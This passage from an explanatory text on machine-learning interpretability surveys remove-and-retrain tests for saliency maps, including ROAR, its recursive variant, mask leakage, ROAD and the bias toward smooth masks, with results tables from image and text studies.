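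5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A lower accuracy gives the method a better score. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also remove pixels at random and pixels that an edge detector picks out. Neither ranking uses the network, so a method that explains the network should beat both.

They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label:

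$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\,z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are random, and the fixed vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for twelve of the inputs. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until informative inputs were removed. This happens because all the inputs share the noise $\eta$, which is about ten times as strong as the signal, and the fitted model uses the uninformative inputs to cancel it. Once those inputs are removed, the original model can no longer cancel the noise, but a retrained model can use the remaining inputs to do so.

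### Results on photographs

The main experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and three photograph datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings and trained five networks for each altered dataset. They also ran a reverse test, in which they kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest. The two tests together required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. The table gives the accuracy (%) with 90% of the pixels removed.

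| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

A network retrained on ImageNet pictures with only a random tenth of each visible still reached 63.5% accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues tested the original network on the same kind of pictures without retraining it, its accuracy was 0.5%. Most of that drop must therefore come from the pictures being unfamiliar to the network rather than from lost information. This is a strong argument against deletion tests that replace pixels with grey and don't retrain the network.

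The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal. The exception in Hooker and colleagues' results was guided backpropagation when only 10% of the pixels were removed, where it did slightly better than random (on Birdsnap, for example, accuracy was 58.5%, against 60.1% for random removal), although they write that all three methods did worse at every fraction. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse than the plain gradient. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.0% after removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, almost the same as with complete images.

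SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, were far better than everything else. Squaring without averaging made the basic methods only slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why combining squaring with averaging worked, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

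### What a poor score means

The map describes a different network from the one in step 3. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues asked whether the test would penalize a correct map of a biased network, such as a network that uses only misleading pixels in the corner of each image.

Retraining can give a correct saliency map a worse score than an incorrect one. In the three-input network $\hat{y} = x_1 + 0.5x_3$, the gradient correctly ranks $x_1$ first. But removing $x_3$ raises the error after retraining more than removing $x_1$ does, because $x_2$ can largely replace $x_1$. A ranking that wrongly put $x_3$ first would therefore score better. Similarly, a map that correctly showed that a horse classifier relied on a source tag would score badly, because a new network trained without the tag could learn to recognize the horses themselves.

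Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls sharply, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the inputs were uninformative or other inputs carried the same information. On this reading, the poor scores of the gradient and integrated gradients show only that plenty of information about the class remained after the highest-ranked pixels were removed, not that these methods misdescribe the network.

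### Recursive removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried to remove the ambiguity about redundant inputs. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a correct map might highlight only "great", but masking that word does not hide the reviewer's opinion, because "liked" remains. Their *recursive* version of the test masks 10% of the words, retrains the network, computes new maps from it, masks another 10%, and repeats until every word is masked. If the retrained network now relies on "liked", a good saliency method should highlight it in the next round.

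In the three-input network, removing the two inputs with the largest gradients, $x_1$ and $x_3$, leaves an error of 0.44. If we instead retrain after removing $x_1$ and recompute the gradient, we remove $x_2$ next and the error rises to 1. On the artificial data with 16 inputs, Madsen and colleagues ranked inputs by the weights of a linear model. Recursive removal matched the ideal order exactly, but the original test did not.

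They then tested eight text datasets with two kinds of network: an LSTM, an older design that reads words in sequence, and RoBERTa, a transformer. To summarize each test in one number, let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking a share $r$ of the words by a given ranking, and $b(r)$ the performance after random masking. The score is

$$100 \times \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

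The score is 0 for a ranking no better than chance and 100 for one that immediately destroys all useful information. "Attention" in the table refers to the weights the LSTM uses to combine the words of a text.

| Task | Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LSTM | 3.1 | 32.5 | 29.8 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 25.4 | 35.1 | – |
| Diabetes in health records | LSTM | 57.4 | 11.4 | 66.5 |
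| Diabetes in health records | RoBERTa | 57.9 | 26.1 | – |
| Logical relation of two sentences | LSTM | 18.7 | −13.9 | 36.5 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | RoBERTa | 50.7 | 56.7 | – |

No method was best in every case, and a method could do well with one network and worse than chance with another. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as the gradient and often scored lower. Recursion mattered most for the long health records, which contain many repetitions. On these records, the gradient did better than random only in the recursive test.

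Masking 10% at a time limits the number of training runs, but it affects the scores. In one reasoning task, RoBERTa still scored 65% when about 30 words were masked in one step based on the gradient. When Madsen and colleagues masked one word at a time and recomputed the gradient after each, its score fell to 30% after ten words.

Recursion makes the other problem worse, because the method has to explain a newly trained network in every round. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates how well a method suits a type of network, not whether its map of one network is right. A follow-up, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), avoids this by training a network on masked texts from the start. Masked words are then normal inputs for the network, so the recursive test can run on it without retraining. This doesn't help the bank's auditor, whose network already exists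 and wasn't trained on masked applications.

### When the mask gives away the class

Removing pixels can also *add* information. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. A perfect saliency map marks the object, which step 2 of ROAR then paints grey. The retrained network can use the position of the grey patch to classify every picture correctly, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

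Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the set of removed positions) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the altered image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as it does when they all have the same grey value.

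To measure this leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks without the pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With the masks from one saliency method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete images. The masks alone could therefore account for nearly all the accuracy that ROAR would measure for this method.

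To fix this, they fill the gaps less conspicuously. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations form a system that a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise to hide the regular pattern. A network trained to spot the replaced pixels did so almost perfectly when they were filled with grey, but made many more mistakes with this method.

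The repair changed the results considerably. A good method should do well both when the test removes the most relevant pixels first and when it removes the least relevant first. The rankings of eight saliency methods in these two tests had a correlation of −0.01 with grey filling and 0.61 with the new filling. When the test removed the most relevant pixels first, the new filling also moved SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients from last to first among four variants, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad came third and fourth.

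With the new filling, retraining also made little difference to the ranking of methods. The correlation between rankings with and without it was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, for *remove and debias*. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. ROAD also tests the network that the map describes. Its reliability on other data depends on how realistic the filled-in values are. Averaging the neighbours works well for photographs because adjacent pixels are similar, but it would make no sense for the bank's table of incomes and postcodes.

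*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) addresses the same leakage but uses a generative model to remove information from the images, which gives the tester less control over what is removed.

In text, a mask can reveal the class in a similar way. Madsen and colleagues describe a method that marks "and" as a sign of a positive review but ignores it in negative ones. After masking, "and" remains only in negative reviews, so it identifies them perfectly. They argue that such leakage can only help the retrained network, so it can make a method look worse than it is but never better.

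### Blurred maps and negative scores

A good score can be misleading for a different reason. In 2019, reviewers had already suspected that the test might favour coarse maps over finely detailed ones. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, confirmed this with masks that had nothing to do with any network. On a collection of bird photographs, they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area:

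| Share of image removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a missing head. The rectangle would therefore score better than most saliency methods on this test, even though it doesn't show which pixels the original network relies on.

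Song and colleagues also blurred existing saliency maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network because it doesn't use the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across unblurred methods, the smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

The blurring result does not necessarily count against the test. A noisy map can contain information that becomes useful only after averaging over neighbouring pixels, so a blurred map might really be a better ranking. That explanation cannot apply to the rectangle, which never contained any information about the network. The rectangle's result also suggests that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects, did well partly because of the shape of their masks. It is unclear how much of their advantage comes from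 this, but anyone using the test should compare a method with random blocks as well as random pixels.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, offer an explanation for the opposite result, in which well-founded methods fail to beat chance. Many methods give negative saliency scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. Suppose a grey coat slightly raises a network's raw score for "horse" but raises the score for "donkey" more. The network converts raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the coat lowers the probability of "horse" and gets a negative saliency score in a picture of a grey horse. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the coat stays in the picture and a retrained network can use it to recognize the horse.

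Ranking pixels by absolute value fixes this problem. In an example with integrated gradients and 90% of the pixels removed, it brought accuracy down to 6% below the result for random removal. In earlier experiments by Hooker and colleagues, squaring the values, which gives the same ranking, similarly moved the basic methods from below random to slightly above it. The signs explain why these methods did worse than chance, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared did so much better.

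The reverse test supports the same conclusion. On Food 101, a network trained on only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the lowest 10% and 68.1% for a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking evidently held a lot of information, probably because strongly negative pixels are as informative as strongly positive ones. The shapes of the masks may also have contributed.

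Cai and colleagues prefer this reverse test, which measures whether the highest-ranked pixels are sufficient, not whether they include everything useful. A method is therefore not penalized for leaving out a second informative pixel that the network never used. Hooker and colleagues had rejected the test because most methods scored within a narrow range. It would also have produced a different winner. On Food 101, SmoothGrad-Squared scored 73.1% with its top 10% of pixels, ten points below ordinary SmoothGrad. Leakage would raise scores in this test instead of lowering them, so the filling needs to be just as inconspicuous.

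### Data with known answers

None of these tests can show which map is right, because the correct map for a photograph is unknown. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) uses 21 small datasets in which simple logic determines the label. The inputs feed into gates such as AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one input is true), and most datasets also contain inputs that have no effect. Proving that an AND gate is true requires all its inputs, while a single false input is enough to prove that it is false.

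Schwenke and Atzmueller compared 14 saliency methods on convolutional networks and small transformers. Their main results come from the networks that classified every case correctly, about three quarters of the total. They checked whether each necessary input scored higher than all the irrelevant ones. Integrated gradients made the fewest mistakes but still failed in about 25% of cases. GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, failed in 53%. Integrated gradients did best with absolute values, which supports the argument about signs.

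Schwenke and Atzmueller then masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input and trained new networks on what remained. The study involved 404,880 networks, including the retraining runs. Since the rules were known, they could calculate how many labels followed logically from the unmasked values. The retrained networks did better than this by 22 percentage points for integrated gradients and 54 for GradCAM++. Informed guessing explains part of the gap, because a partly masked AND gate is more likely to be false than true. After allowing for such guesses, a gap of 4 to 21 points remained, depending on the method. The networks must have learned something from the pattern of masks, so leakage isn't limited to recognizable outlines in photographs.

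In an overall ranking that combined several such measures, integrated gradients and LRP-Rollout (which combines attention weights across the layers of a transformer) tied for first, followed by plain attention. No method was reliable on every kind of dataset, and XOR was generally difficult.

Some of these failures are not errors in the maps. A network can classify every case correctly and still respond to irrelevant inputs. Its output might move from 0.90 to 0.95 when one of them changes, without ever changing the class. A correct map should then give that input some relevance. Schwenke and Atzmueller mention this limitation. Their results are better evidence that saliency maps are a poor guide to the logic of a task than that the maps misrepresent what a network does.

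### Which methods do well now?

The answer still depends on the test. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a new variant of integrated gradients had the best ROAR score on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to about 30% after half the pixels were removed, a much steeper fall than with the competing methods. But smoother maps also score better on this test, so the comparison is fair only if the masks are similarly smooth.

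Tests without retraining remain common, especially for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blacks out 196 patches one by one and scores a method by how much longer the model stays accurate when the least important patches are removed first than when the most important are. Its own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382 on ImageNet, ahead of AGCAM (0.369), LRP (0.340) and attention rollout (0.269). BiCAM's lead over AGCAM came entirely from identifying unimportant patches, and AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first. Blacking out patches produces images unlike those the model was trained on.

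*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks, also without retraining, and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. GradCAM and GradCAM++ were best at locating the right object by the usual measure, which only requires the highest-scoring spot to lie inside a box around the object. A stricter measure using the object's exact outline showed that much of this success came from the box being an easy target. Attention rollout gave the most stable maps but located objects poorly. One popular measure of faithfulness, the correlation between saliency scores and changes in the output, hardly distinguished the methods.

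*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar images. This is an advantage over blacking out patches, but mask shape causes more problems with retraining than with a fixed network. The evidence for a saliency method would be much stronger if it did well with and without retraining, with inconspicuous filling, and against random blocks than if it won any single test.

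### How the test differs from partial retraining

Partial retraining scores a single input by removing it from every example and adapting the network's existing weights. ROAR scores a saliency method instead. It removes thousands of pixels at once, choosing different ones in each image, and retrains the network from scratch.

Mask leakage arises because the missing pixels vary from image to image. If the same inputs are missing from every example, the mask is constant and can't carry information about the class. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies such a version of ROAR to tabular data. It averages the saliency scores over all training examples and replaces the same top-ranked inputs with their means in every row before retraining. This version can't test individual explanations, but its result is much closer to the relevance that partial retraining estimates. However, one of the paper's two datasets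 contains 30,000 credit-card customers, and the original model predicts their defaults with an accuracy of 77.4%. Since about 78% of these customers did not default, always predicting "no default" would do as well, and removing inputs can hardly lower the accuracy further.

Because a ROAR network learns new weights, it can exploit grey patches or a duplicate signal that the original network ignored. In the quickest version of their test, Cai and colleagues limit this relearning by keeping the original network's hidden layers fixed. They retrain only the final layer, which turns hidden activities into classes, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes. This is about 100 times as fast as full retraining, and the score depends more on what the original network had learned. This method resembles the last step of partial retraining, but omits the earlier steps that repair the hidden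 units.

One could also use those earlier steps and refit the first layer so that the altered images produce the incoming activities recorded from the original ones. The regression would be as simple as before, but it would work less well because the missing pixels differ from image to image. If one input were always missing, its correlated neighbours could permanently take over its weight. Here, a neighbour that fills in for a missing pixel in one image may itself be missing in the next, and a single set of weights has to work for both images.
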